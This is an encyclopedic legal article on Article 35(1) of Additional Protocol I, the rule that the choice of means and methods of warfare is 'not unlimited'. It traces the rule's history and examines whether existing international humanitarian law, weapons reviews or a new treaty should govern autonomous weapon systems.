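# Article 35(1) of Additional Protocol I and limits on autonomous weapons

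## The rule and its origins

Article 35(1) of Additional Protocol I is a one-sentence rule that parties to an armed conflict do not have an unlimited right to choose their weapons and tactics. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how parties fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. A diplomatic conference in Geneva adopted the Protocol in June 1977, adding rules on international armed conflict to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and it entered into force on 7 December 1978. Hardly any state disputes the rule in Article 35(1), but states disagree about what it means for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention.

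Some weapons of roughly this kind have been at sea for decades. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, lists the American Phalanx among air-defence systems "with autonomous engagement". Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on a warship's deck, used as the last defence against incoming missiles. A missile skimming the waves may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so they can put the gun into an automatic mode. Its radar then finds and tracks fast objects coming towards the ship, its computer works out which of them count as threats, and the gun fires. The human decision is made earlier, when someone switches the mode on. Phalanx attracts little objection because it mostly shoots at missiles over open water. People worry about weapons that would do the same to people and vehicles in places where civilians live.

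States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties, adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument.

### What the sentence covers

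Article 35(1) reads, "In any armed conflict, the right of the Parties to the conflict to choose ..." Nearly every word has a history, and a few matter a good deal for autonomous weapons.

Article 35(1) treats the choice of weapons as a "right" and then limits it, rather than allowing states only the weapons the law permits. The International Court of Justice took the same starting point in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It found no rule that specifically authorised their use, but did not treat that as settling the matter, because state practice shows that a weapon becomes illegal through prohibition, not through a lack of authorisation. So anyone who thinks a new kind of weapon is unlawful has to point to a rule against it, and the state fielding it does not have to point to a rule allowing it.

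In Article 35(1), the verb "choose" applies to weapons and tactics. Choosing whom or what to attack falls under other articles, above all Article 48, which requires parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. The two choices are easy to separate with a rifle but hard to separate with an autonomous weapon, because the commander chooses the weapon and the weapon then selects the target.

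No treaty defines "methods" or "means", but *Means and Methods of Warfare*, by Demeyere and Ruys, summarises the settled usage. Means are weapons and the systems that launch or deliver them. Methods are tactics, including how a party uses its weapons. A 2013 manual on air and missile warfare, which Ulgen quotes, gives bombing as an example of a method in the broad sense and high-altitude bombing as an example of a specific tactic. Phalanx is therefore a means of warfare. Leaving it in automatic mode in a strait full of airliners and fishing boats would be a method, and so would keeping it in manual mode until the radar shows a missile. A party that hands target selection to a machine has arguably chosen a method as well as a means, and Article 35(1) covers both.

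The double negative "not unlimited" rules out only the extreme case in which the law sets no limits at all. A law that banned a single type of bullet and nothing else would satisfy it, as would a law that banned almost everything. Article 35(1) alone establishes only that limits exist, so a commander has to find the actual limits in the specific prohibitions elsewhere in IHL.

### How the wording developed

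The idea that states have a limited choice of weapons is older than the phrase "not unlimited". It appears, without those words, in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia had developed a bullet that exploded on hitting soft targets and did not want it to come into general use, so it invited other governments to St Petersburg to renounce it. They agreed to give up explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes. According to the Declaration's preamble, in the English translation reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), "the only legitimate object" of states in war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy", and disabling as many men as possible is enough for that. Weapons that needlessly worsen the suffering of men already disabled therefore go beyond that object. The preamble thus derives a limit on weapons from the limited aim of war.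 Greenwood, in *The Law of Weaponry*, considers the Declaration the first treaty to recognise the ban on weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

In the last paragraph of the declaration, the governments at St Petersburg also reserved the right to come to a further understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" about future improvements that science might bring to armaments. They evidently did not expect the preamble to settle such cases by itself.

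The phrase began to take shape in Brussels in 1874, at another conference that Russia had proposed. Article 12 of the Brussels Declaration stated that the laws of war do not recognise in belligerents "an unlimited power in the adoption of means of injuring the enemy". Article 13, which opened with the words "According to this principle", listed forbidden acts. The Declaration never entered into force, but in 1880 the Institute of International Law, a private body of scholars, reused the sentence from Article 12 in its Oxford Manual, with "liberty" in place of "power". The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 took over much of the rest of the Declaration. The American military lawyer George B. Davis noted in *Working Memoranda* that the Hague delegates had adopted many of the Brussels articles "without substantial change".

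Article 22 of the Hague Regulations, worded identically in 1899 and 1907, states the rule in something close to its modern form: "The right of belligerents to adopt means of injuring the enemy is not unlimited." The delegates had changed "power" to "right". They had also weakened the link between the rule and the list of prohibitions after it. The Brussels list was introduced with "according to this principle", whereas the list in Article 23 of the Hague Regulations begins "In addition to the prohibitions provided by special Conventions". The prohibitions therefore follow from the principle in the Brussels wording but only appear alongside it in the Hague wording. A connecting phrase should not be given too much weight, but this one is an early trace of a continuing disagreement over whether the general rule is itself a source of limits or only a statement of them.

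The sentence then stayed unchanged for sixty years, through two world wars and the introduction of bomber aircraft. In December 1968, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 2444 on human rights in armed conflicts, which affirmed principles that a Red Cross conference had laid down in Vienna in 1965. The first principle was the Hague sentence, with "belligerents" changed to "the parties to a conflict". The Assembly addressed the principles to all "governmental and other authorities" responsible for action in armed conflicts, which includes rebel forces as well as states.

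The ICRC sent governments its draft of the new Protocol in June 1973. The sentence was Article 33(1) there, and the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols* included a short official comment on it: "This is a basic rule". The draft's other provisions on the conduct of hostilities, the comment continued, were specific applications of the principle. The ICRC even counted several articles protecting the wounded and medical staff as instances of it, on the ground that they too restrict how one may injure an enemy. That is the Brussels view of the sentence, a principle with the particular rules as its offspring. The diplomatic conference that met from 1974 to 1977 then changed the draft in several places. (Most of the contributors to the standard commentary on the result, Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987), in *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, had attended it as members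 of the ICRC's delegation.)

| Text | Whose freedom | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels Declaration, Article 12 (1874) | belligerents | adoption | means of injuring the enemy |
| Hague Regulations, Article 22 (1899, 1907) | belligerents | adopt | means of injuring the enemy |
| Resolution 2444 (1968) | parties to a conflict | adopt | means of injuring the enemy |
| ICRC draft, Article 33(1) (1973) | parties and members of their armed forces | adopt | methods and means of combat |
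| Protocol I, Article 35(1) (1977) | parties to the conflict | choose | methods or means of warfare |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem to. The move from "adopt" to "choose" is largely an artefact of translation, since the French texts of 1874, 1899 and 1907 already had *choix*, "choice". The word "methods" was new, and Meyrowitz (2021), in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, points out that Protocol I extended the older law in this respect. But the Hague list had always covered tactics as well as weapons. Article 23 forbade killing by treachery and declaring that no quarter would be given, so the conference was making explicit what the Hague delegates had taken for granted.

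The more interesting change is that the final text drops "members of their armed forces", so the freedom to choose and the limit on it belong to the party as a whole. Placing the duty on the party is convenient for a weapon whose behaviour depends on decisions by a procurement office, a software team and a ship's captain, because none of them makes the whole choice alone.

### The doctrine of Kriegsraison

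A rule that denies only total freedom is meaningful because people once claimed that freedom, or something near it. The German maxim for this claim was *Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier*, which Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, translates as necessity in war overruling the manner of warfare. According to Schmitt, the idea that military necessity can justify departing from the strict rules of international law comes from this nineteenth-century doctrine.

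The doctrine's defenders accepted that armies should ordinarily follow the customs of war, but held that the obligation lapses when following them would prevent victory or expose an army to extreme danger. This lets the commander who wants to break a rule judge whether the danger is extreme enough, and commanders in the middle of a battle tend to decide that it is. The rules, including any limits on the choice of weapons, would then bind an army only when following them carried no disadvantage.

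The phrase "not unlimited" leaves no room for a general exception for military necessity, under which the freedom to choose means of warfare would become total in an emergency. There is also a good argument that such an exception would count necessity twice. The states at The Hague wrote in the preamble to their Convention that they had framed its wording to diminish the evils of war "as far as military requirements permit". They had therefore already considered necessity when deciding how strict the rules should be. Where they wanted a commander to be able to plead it again, they wrote that into the particular rule, as in the ban on destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it.

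American judges at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine in the Hostage Case of 1948, against German generals who had commanded in south-eastern Europe. The tribunal held: "Military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules." Modern definitions of military necessity include this limit. The British military manual, which Demeyere and Ruys follow, confines military necessity to force "not otherwise prohibited by the law of armed conflict", so an unlawful act cannot be necessary in the legal sense. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to Union forces in 1863, already had a similar condition.

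The Brussels delegates settled on their version of the sentence in 1874, some years before German jurists gave Kriegsraison its best-known academic form, so saying that the sentence was written to refute the doctrine somewhat oversimplifies its origins. By 1977 the drafters knew this history, and repeating the Hague sentence at the start of the Protocol's rules on combat was a way of ruling the doctrine out again.

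Ulgen argues that a more recent doctrine, the "beyond-limits warfare" developed by the Chinese military in the 1990s, conflicts with the principle in Article 35(1) because its key feature is the acceptance of unlimited methods and means. Ulgen also concedes that the doctrine sets some limits, such as requiring limited objectives and excluding atomic weapons. Much of what it treats as unlimited is the range of arenas in which one might fight, from finance to outer space. This differs from the old German claim and threatens the rule less directly.

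### Whom the rule binds

As a treaty provision, Article 35(1) binds the Protocol's parties, which now number more than 170. The phrase "in any armed conflict" covers only the conflicts to which the Protocol applies, which are wars between states, occupations and certain wars of national liberation, but not ordinary civil wars. The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it, and India and Israel have not joined. All three have a serious interest in military technology, so it matters whether the rule binds them independently of the treaty.

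The rule binds the United States through the Hague Regulations, which are part of a 1907 convention that it ratified. Other states are bound whether or not they ratified the convention, because the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found in 1946 that the Hague rules had become declaratory of the laws and customs of war by 1939, and custom binds all states. In 1972 the general counsel of the US Department of Defense wrote that the United States regarded the principles in Resolution 2444, which include a later version of the rule, as declaratory of existing customary law.

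The ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law does not include the "not unlimited" principle among its 161 numbered rules. The study's chapter on general principles for weapons starts with Rule 70, the prohibition of means and methods of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* treats that prohibition as custom in both international and non-international conflicts, so at least this limit applies in civil wars. The omission more likely reflects the study's method than doubt about the principle, which the ICRC's own *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* calls "a basic tenet" of international humanitarian law. The study collected state practice for and against each rule, and it is hard to imagine practice against this one, short of a government announcing that it recognised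 no limits.

The International Court of Justice treated the sentence as law in 1996. It wrote that states "do not have unlimited freedom of choice of means in the weapons they use", and presented this as an application of the ban on unnecessary suffering. The Court thus derived the general sentence from a particular prohibition, the reverse of the ICRC's reasoning in 1973. If the Court is right about the order, Article 35(1) is a summary and is unlikely to provide a new limit.

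It is harder to say how much of the rest of the Protocol binds states that have not joined it. The usual answer, which Sandoz gives in *Commentary*, is that the 1977 conference set out both to reaffirm the law and to develop it, and that the reaffirmed rules bind all states while the new ones bind only the parties. In a 1995 report, when 137 states had joined the Protocol and 54 had not, the ICRC argued that the conduct of those 54 could not by itself determine custom. A known weakness of this argument is that when most states already follow a rule because a treaty obliges them to, their conduct is poor evidence that they would feel bound without it. This problem barely affects Article 35(1), because its rule was custom long before the treaty.

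The Italian judge Fausto Pocar draws a distinction that helps determine whether rules derived from Article 35(1) bind states outside the Protocol. If a treaty adds a new element to a customary principle, that element binds only the states that accept the treaty. If the treaty spells out something the principle already entails "by necessary implication", other states are bound too, because otherwise they could narrow a principle they have already accepted by staying outside the treaty. For autonomous weapons, this means that if a requirement of human control over the use of force follows necessarily from the old customary rules, it already binds the United States, India and Israel. If it is a new element, it will bind them only when they agree to it, or when a new custom develops without their objecting.

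## The view that existing law is enough

States that see no need for new limits on autonomous weapons accept Article 35(1). They argue that it records the existence of limits, which other rules of IHL set, and that those rules already cover weapons that select their own targets.

The United States has argued for more than a decade that existing law is enough. In *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), it told other governments at an early CCW meeting that no specific provision of IHL prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. Its later papers still treat the use of autonomous weapons as subject to existing law. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) describes the law of war as "a robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons", and *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) goes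 through the rules on attacks to show how a commander could comply with them.

In 2022 Russia submitted its own working paper on how international law applies to these weapons (listed in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in 2023 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute). In 2024 Russia told the UN Secretary-General that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions or for adapting IHL. Britain put the burden of proof on the critics, saying in a 2019 statement that nobody had offered "clearly articulated empirical evidence" that existing regulation was inadequate (quoted by the American law professor Jensen in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2020).

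Some of these states still want to write the law down in more detail, in a text that in their view would restate limits that already bind them. The United States wrote in a 2024 submission that IHL "already provides the applicable framework", and added that states should spell out how its rules apply to autonomous weapons. In *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL. The sponsors of the 2025 version included Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025).

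The draft *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts reflects much of this view. Its second part opens with a slightly reworded version of the Article 35(1) sentence. The next paragraph applies IHL to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and the one after it places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

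### What the sentence does alone

The words about past, present and future weapons come from the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). That opinion is also the best available test of how far the "not unlimited" rule can restrict weapons on its own. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. No treaty banned them outright at the time, so the answer depended heavily on the general rules.

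In paragraph 77 the Court quoted the Hague version of the sentence and gave it as the reason why "a body of legal prescriptions" governs military operations. It did not derive the sentence from the ban on unnecessary suffering until paragraph 78, where it named that ban and the distinction between civilians and combatants as two cardinal principles. Lawyers can therefore cite paragraph 77 to argue that Article 35(1) is a source of limits, or paragraph 78 to argue that it is a summary.

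The outcome did not depend on which of them is right. By eleven votes to three, the Court found no "comprehensive and universal prohibition" of nuclear weapons as such in treaty or custom. The judges split seven to seven on a second finding, which passed on the president's casting vote. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The Court based this second finding on the particular requirements of humanitarian law, especially those protecting civilians and combatants.

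If Article 35(1) did not ban nuclear weapons, it is hard to see how it could ban a gun that aims itself but complies with the specific rules of the law of war.

Article 35(1) does rule out the argument that states may choose autonomous weapons freely because no treaty bans them. Someone could base that argument on the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, in which an earlier world court wrote that nobody may presume restrictions on the independence of states. Governments have since read this to mean that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana, in a dissent that the International Court of Justice (1996) published with its opinion, explained that on this reading states have a right to use nuclear weapons if no rule prohibits them. But Article 35(1) limits the freedom to choose weapons from the outset,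 so a government that finds no specific ban must still check the general rules.

This reply is sound but modest, because the United States already accepts that the general rules apply.

Shahabuddeen also argued that a call for a convention "does not necessarily imply that the conduct was not already forbidden". He gave the example of genocide. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was already a crime under international law, and in the same resolution called for a draft convention on it. His argument bears on the campaign for a treaty because supporters of the existing law sometimes treat a demand for new rules as an admission that the old ones permit the conduct.

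### Rules on weapons and rules on attacks

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the best-known legal defence of the existing rules. Both taught at the US Naval War College and were responding to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban the year before. They mainly object that the campaigners conflated two kinds of rule. Some rules make a weapon unlawful in itself, so an army may not use biological weapons even against enemy soldiers. Others govern how lawful weapons are used and forbid, for example, shooting a prisoner with a rifle.

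Article 35(2) belongs to the first kind. It prohibits weapons and methods "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning harm to combatants that serves no military purpose. As Schmitt and Thurnher point out, the rule concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, not how the weapon found that person. An autonomous drone would break the rule if it carried a bomb whose fragments surgeons could not locate, but so would a piloted aircraft carrying the same bomb. This is a difficulty for anyone trying to derive a limit on autonomy from Article 35(1), because the Court tied the sentence in paragraph 78 to the prohibition of unnecessary suffering.

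The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons is more relevant to autonomy. Article 51(4) prohibits attacks with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Customary law also bans the weapons themselves. Schmitt and Thurnher use the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War to show how narrow this ban is. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert if it is confined to that area.

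Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if there are no circumstances, "given its intended use", in which it can discriminate. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, sets a stricter test, under which users must be able to comply with IHL in all the normal or expected circumstances of use. How much the two tests differ in practice depends largely on how a state describes the intended use. A state that writes "desert only" can approve a weapon that would fail if the state had written "towns". Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an anti-personnel system designed for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians there.

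The two sides disagree more sharply about systems whose workings nobody can explain. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it amounts to "blind firing", and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The United States asks how accurately and consistently a system selects the right targets, and agrees that one that struck civilian objects at random would be unlawful. The American test seems closer to the wording of Article 51(4), since a user can direct a weapon that reliably hits the chosen target. But test results are evidence of reliability only in conditions like those of the test, and it is difficult to know which conditions those are without an explanation of why the system succeeded.

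Most of the limits come from the rules on attacks, starting with the duty of distinction in Article 48. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon that can tell military from civilian aircraft. Using it with the sensors for this switched off, where airliners might be flying, would be unlawful even though the weapon itself is lawful.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. American forces already use a standard procedure to estimate civilian harm based on blast effects, building materials and the likely presence of people, and Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a machine to do something similar. They concede that a machine would struggle to assess military advantage, which changes during a war. Destroying a command post, for example,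 brings a greater advantage early in a war than after the enemy's forces have fallen into disarray, even if the attack is likely to kill five civilians in both cases.

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify targets, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. This rule can favour or oppose the use of autonomous weapons. The United States suggests that a system able to pick out enemy forces entering an area might spare more civilians than a minefield or artillery, in which case using it could be a required precaution. The ICRC replies that if a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower alternative is feasible, Article 57 may require the alternative.

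Part of Schmitt and Thurnher's 2013 argument is out of date. They called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. According to the ICRC, armed forces now use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and often under human supervision.

### Whether the law requires human judgement

None of these rules mentions a human decision about each target. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a machine would satisfy the law if it could one day do the analysis as well as a person. He adds that the CCW parties have never agreed that IHL requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets.

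Human judgement has sometimes failed badly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was diving to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. The case is good evidence that a person in the loop does not guarantee the right result, but it does not establish whom the law makes responsible for reaching that result.

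The text of Article 57 gives Jensen mixed support. One clause requires the cancellation of an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, without specifying to whom. But the duties to verify targets and choose weapons with care fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in 1977 the drafters can only have meant people. Jensen quotes the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who answers that the human-centred approach is merely a product of the law's history and that an alternative is worth exploring. That may be so, but it is an argument for changing the law and does not support the view that existing law is enough.

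The American position does not depend on Jensen's argument. The United States wrote in 2017 that a weapon need not determine whether its target is a military objective, because the people who use it must do so lawfully. Homing missiles have worked this way for many years. The ICRC also starts from the premise that people bear the law's duties, but it concludes that they cannot delegate the legal assessment to a machine. The two therefore disagree about how much users must know about the eventual strike when they switch the weapon on.

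The hardest of the three cases in the 2019 American paper involves a weapon that strikes targets its commander does not know about in advance, such as a system that shoots down incoming rockets. The United States argues that the commander can still meet every rule. She intends to hit only projectiles, and testing has shown that the system fires reliably at them and at nothing else. To reduce the remaining risk, she can use rounds that destroy themselves in flight, warn civilian aircraft and monitor the system. Her judgement covers a class of targets in one place for as long as the system is on.

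The ICRC accepts that advance judgement of this kind is possible, but only under strict constraints. Since the user does not choose the particular target or the moment of attack, she must assess beforehand every strike that might occur throughout the area and period of operation. That is manageable for enemy missiles or warships, which are military objectives by nature. It is much harder for a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed, because the truck is a lawful target only while it serves the enemy. It may be close to impossible for people, because a sensor may struggle to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one preparing to fire it. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations. This is still not a claim that existing law bans all such weapons in themselves.

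Much of the dispute is about what counts as an "attack", because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks. The United States maintains that activating a weapon may not be an attack, and that a single firing may be only part of one. The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation, and cites the CCW's 1996 rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment the mines are laid. On the ICRC's reading, each possible strike must pass the proportionality test separately, unless the strikes belong together, as when several drones attack the radars of one air-defence network. On the American reading, a commander may weigh the overall risk of activating the system against the overall advantage. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle the question, and the ICRC acknowledges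 that views differ.

On balance, existing law seems to require a person to judge whether an attack is lawful. This requirement follows from the old rules by necessary implication, in Pocar's sense, so it also binds states outside the Protocol. The rules do not imply a duty to approve each target, since anti-tank mines have always struck vehicles that nobody picked out individually, and states have not treated them as unlawful for that reason. The existing rules do not settle how large an area or how long a period one human judgement can cover. The longer a weapon operates, the less the commander can infer from her original assessment about what it will hit, but Article 57 requires what is "feasible" and sets no time limit.

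### How a weapons review works

A state is supposed to find these problems before it fields a weapon. Article 36 requires parties to the Protocol that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes the usual steps of a review. Reviewers first establish that Article 36 applies, then look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If they find none, they turn to the general rules, such as those on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, not by possible misuse. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review, whatever the seller says about legality.

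The reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works, so that the review informs the rules on its use.

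American reviews generally concentrate on whether a weapon is illegal in itself. The United States explains that most targeting questions depend on the facts of a particular operation. That makes sense for a rifle, but engineers write part of an autonomous weapon's targeting decision into its software long before any battle, when they specify what the sensors must detect before the weapon fires. In the same paper, the United States recognises that these weapons seem "unique in the degree" to which they allow lawyers to consider targeting during development. A review that considered only whether the weapon is illegal in itself would miss much of what the software will later do.

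Systems that learn are harder to review. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may reflect "more luck than judgement". Training data may leave out conditions that the weapon later meets, and an enemy might disguise a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. A system that keeps learning in the field may also start to behave differently from the version the reviewers approved.

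When a weapon changes after its legal review, the usual answer is to review it again. Buchan thinks a new review is required only if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one, but modifying defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would. The United States, in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), recommends checking whether modifications raise legal issues. The ICRC requires a new review when machine learning alters how a system selects or engages targets. Australia plans to extend its reviews across an autonomous weapon's whole service life, which Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require.

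A material-change test works well when engineers make the changes, because they know about them. A learning system can change without anyone deciding to change it, so somebody has to monitor it closely enough to notice. The simplest solution is to stop the system learning before it enters service and to review each software update that affects targeting. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to confine it to defensive tasks or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout its use. If such conditions are unworkable or inadequate, the reviewers may have to reject the weapon. Reviewers can therefore require human control in an ordinary Article 36 review, without a new treaty, which is probably the best evidence that existing law is enough.

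However, fewer than twenty states are known to do these reviews, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites. Those states usually keep the results secret, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, while Israel praises reviews without calling them a customary duty. Buchan argues that the general duty to ensure respect for IHL obliges every state to carry out some review before fielding a weapon, though a narrower one than Article 36 requires.

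## The view that new limits are needed

Most supporters of new limits agree that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons and bans some of them. The ICRC accepted this in its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. It wants a treaty because states disagree about what the existing restrictions require, and because it thinks those restrictions leave some humanitarian and ethical problems unaddressed. This argument starts from Article 35(1) but relies on it only to a small extent.

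### From a limited right to a new treaty

The argument has four steps:

1. Parties to a conflict have a limited right to choose their weapons and tactics.
2. The limits serve humanity as well as military need.
3. Users of some autonomous weapons cannot foresee what the weapons will strike, or where or when.
4. Such weapons therefore threaten what the limits are for, and states should agree on specific limits for them.

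Article 35(1) establishes only that the right to choose methods or means of warfare is limited. The idea that the limits serve humanity comes from other texts, such as the preamble to the St Petersburg Declaration, which was meant to fix the point at which "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". Hardly any government would dispute this idea.

The claim about foresight is factual. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches what the ICRC (2021) calls a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle. The user doesn't know the specific target, but this matters much more for some weapons than for others. The captain of a ship with Phalanx knows that the gun will fire at something fast heading for the ship. Someone who sends a drone to hunt for trucks in a farming district all day knows far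 less. So the lack of foresight supports strict limits on some systems and light ones on others.

The call for specific limits is a political judgement. A government could accept the preceding arguments and still prefer better training or stricter weapons reviews. Amoroso (2025), in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law*, finds the existing rules "reasonably satisfactory" but still wants a treaty. He argues that soldiers need rules they can apply without complicated legal interpretation. A treaty could also add rules based on shared ethical concerns and set up monitoring and peer review, which would help address the secrecy of national weapons reviews. The ICRC also worries that, without new rules, the way armies use these weapons will gradually erode the protections people have now.

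People often invoke the "not unlimited" principle for a more modest purpose than calling for new limits. The ICRC opened its 2006 guide to weapons reviews with the principle to explain why states should check new weapons against existing law. Goussac (2021), in a report with colleagues at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, applies it to autonomous weapon systems (AWS) in a heading, "The development and use of AWS is not unlimited", but the heading comes at the end of a chapter on existing law. Austria has gone further and called for limits that states had not yet agreed. Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes its call for "clear legally binding rules" on what states would find unacceptable and what they would accept "within agreed limits".

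Supporters of a new treaty do not need to claim that Article 35(1) already contains a ban. Anyone who does claim this faces a good objection, which is that "not unlimited" does not specify which limit to add. Negotiators have previously set limits that they could not have deduced from a principle, such as the 400-gramme line drawn at St Petersburg and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions' exemption for certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions. In both cases, they looked at what the weapons did to people and what armies wanted them for, and then bargained.

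### The CCW and the ban on blinding lasers

States have invoked the principle before when adding new limits. In the preamble to the CCW, the parties base themselves on the principle that the right to choose methods or means of warfare is not unlimited, and on the ban on unnecessary suffering. The preamble also reaffirms the need to continue the "codification and progressive development" of the law, which means writing down existing rules and making new ones. The CCW's protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, beginning in 1980 with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) all cite the same principle in their preambles. Because drafters copy one another's preambles, this is weak evidence that they derived the bans from the principle, but better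 evidence that they saw no conflict between affirming the general rule and adding to it.

The most useful precedent is the CCW's fourth protocol, on blinding lasers. By the 1980s armies could plausibly build lasers to blind soldiers permanently from a distance, and governments disagreed about whether the ban on unnecessary suffering already covered them. Sweden pressed for a specific prohibition. US Army lawyers concluded in a 1988 memorandum that blinding a soldier would not cause unnecessary suffering, compared with other wounds on a modern battlefield. That argument has some logic, since the law lets soldiers kill each other. In October 1995 the CCW parties adopted a protocol prohibiting laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, without having to decide whether the general rule already banned them.

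The protocol is also narrow. It allows lasers that measure distances or attack optical equipment, and it does not cover blindness caused incidentally by legitimate uses. The ICRC points out that bans like this one have not stopped armies from developing similar technology for use against objects. It also thinks the laser ban succeeded partly because nobody had yet fielded the weapons. On that reasoning, there may still be time to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted humans.

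Autonomy is harder to ban than blinding lasers. A blinding laser is a distinct device with an unpleasant purpose and fairly limited military value, whereas autonomy can be a setting on a weapon that also works under human control. The ICRC notes that a remote-controlled weapon that already identifies targets might need only a software upgrade, or a change of doctrine, to start attacking them by itself. A drone that waits for a human to approve the strike also looks the same from the outside as one that does not.

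### What the Martens clause adds

Supporters of new rules also often cite the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at The Hague in 1899. Under the version in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles of international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Ulgen explains that the clause began as a way around a deadlock. Smaller states wanted the law to treat inhabitants who took up arms against an occupying army as lawful combatants, but could not get a majority. The clause left the protection of such inhabitants to case-by-case interpretation.

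Article 35(1) contains no standard for judging a weapon, but the Martens clause offers two, humanity and public conscience. Both seem to allow objections unrelated to how many civilians a weapon kills. The ICRC makes such an objection, on ethical grounds, to "death by algorithm". It argues that killing on the basis of sensor data denies the dignity of the person killed and removes the chance that a human will hold back when the law would allow shooting. A sceptic could answer that an artillery crew firing at a map reference never sees its victims either, and that being killed by a shell is not obviously more dignified. The ICRC can reply that a person at least chose to shell that target, though this may not persuade everyone.

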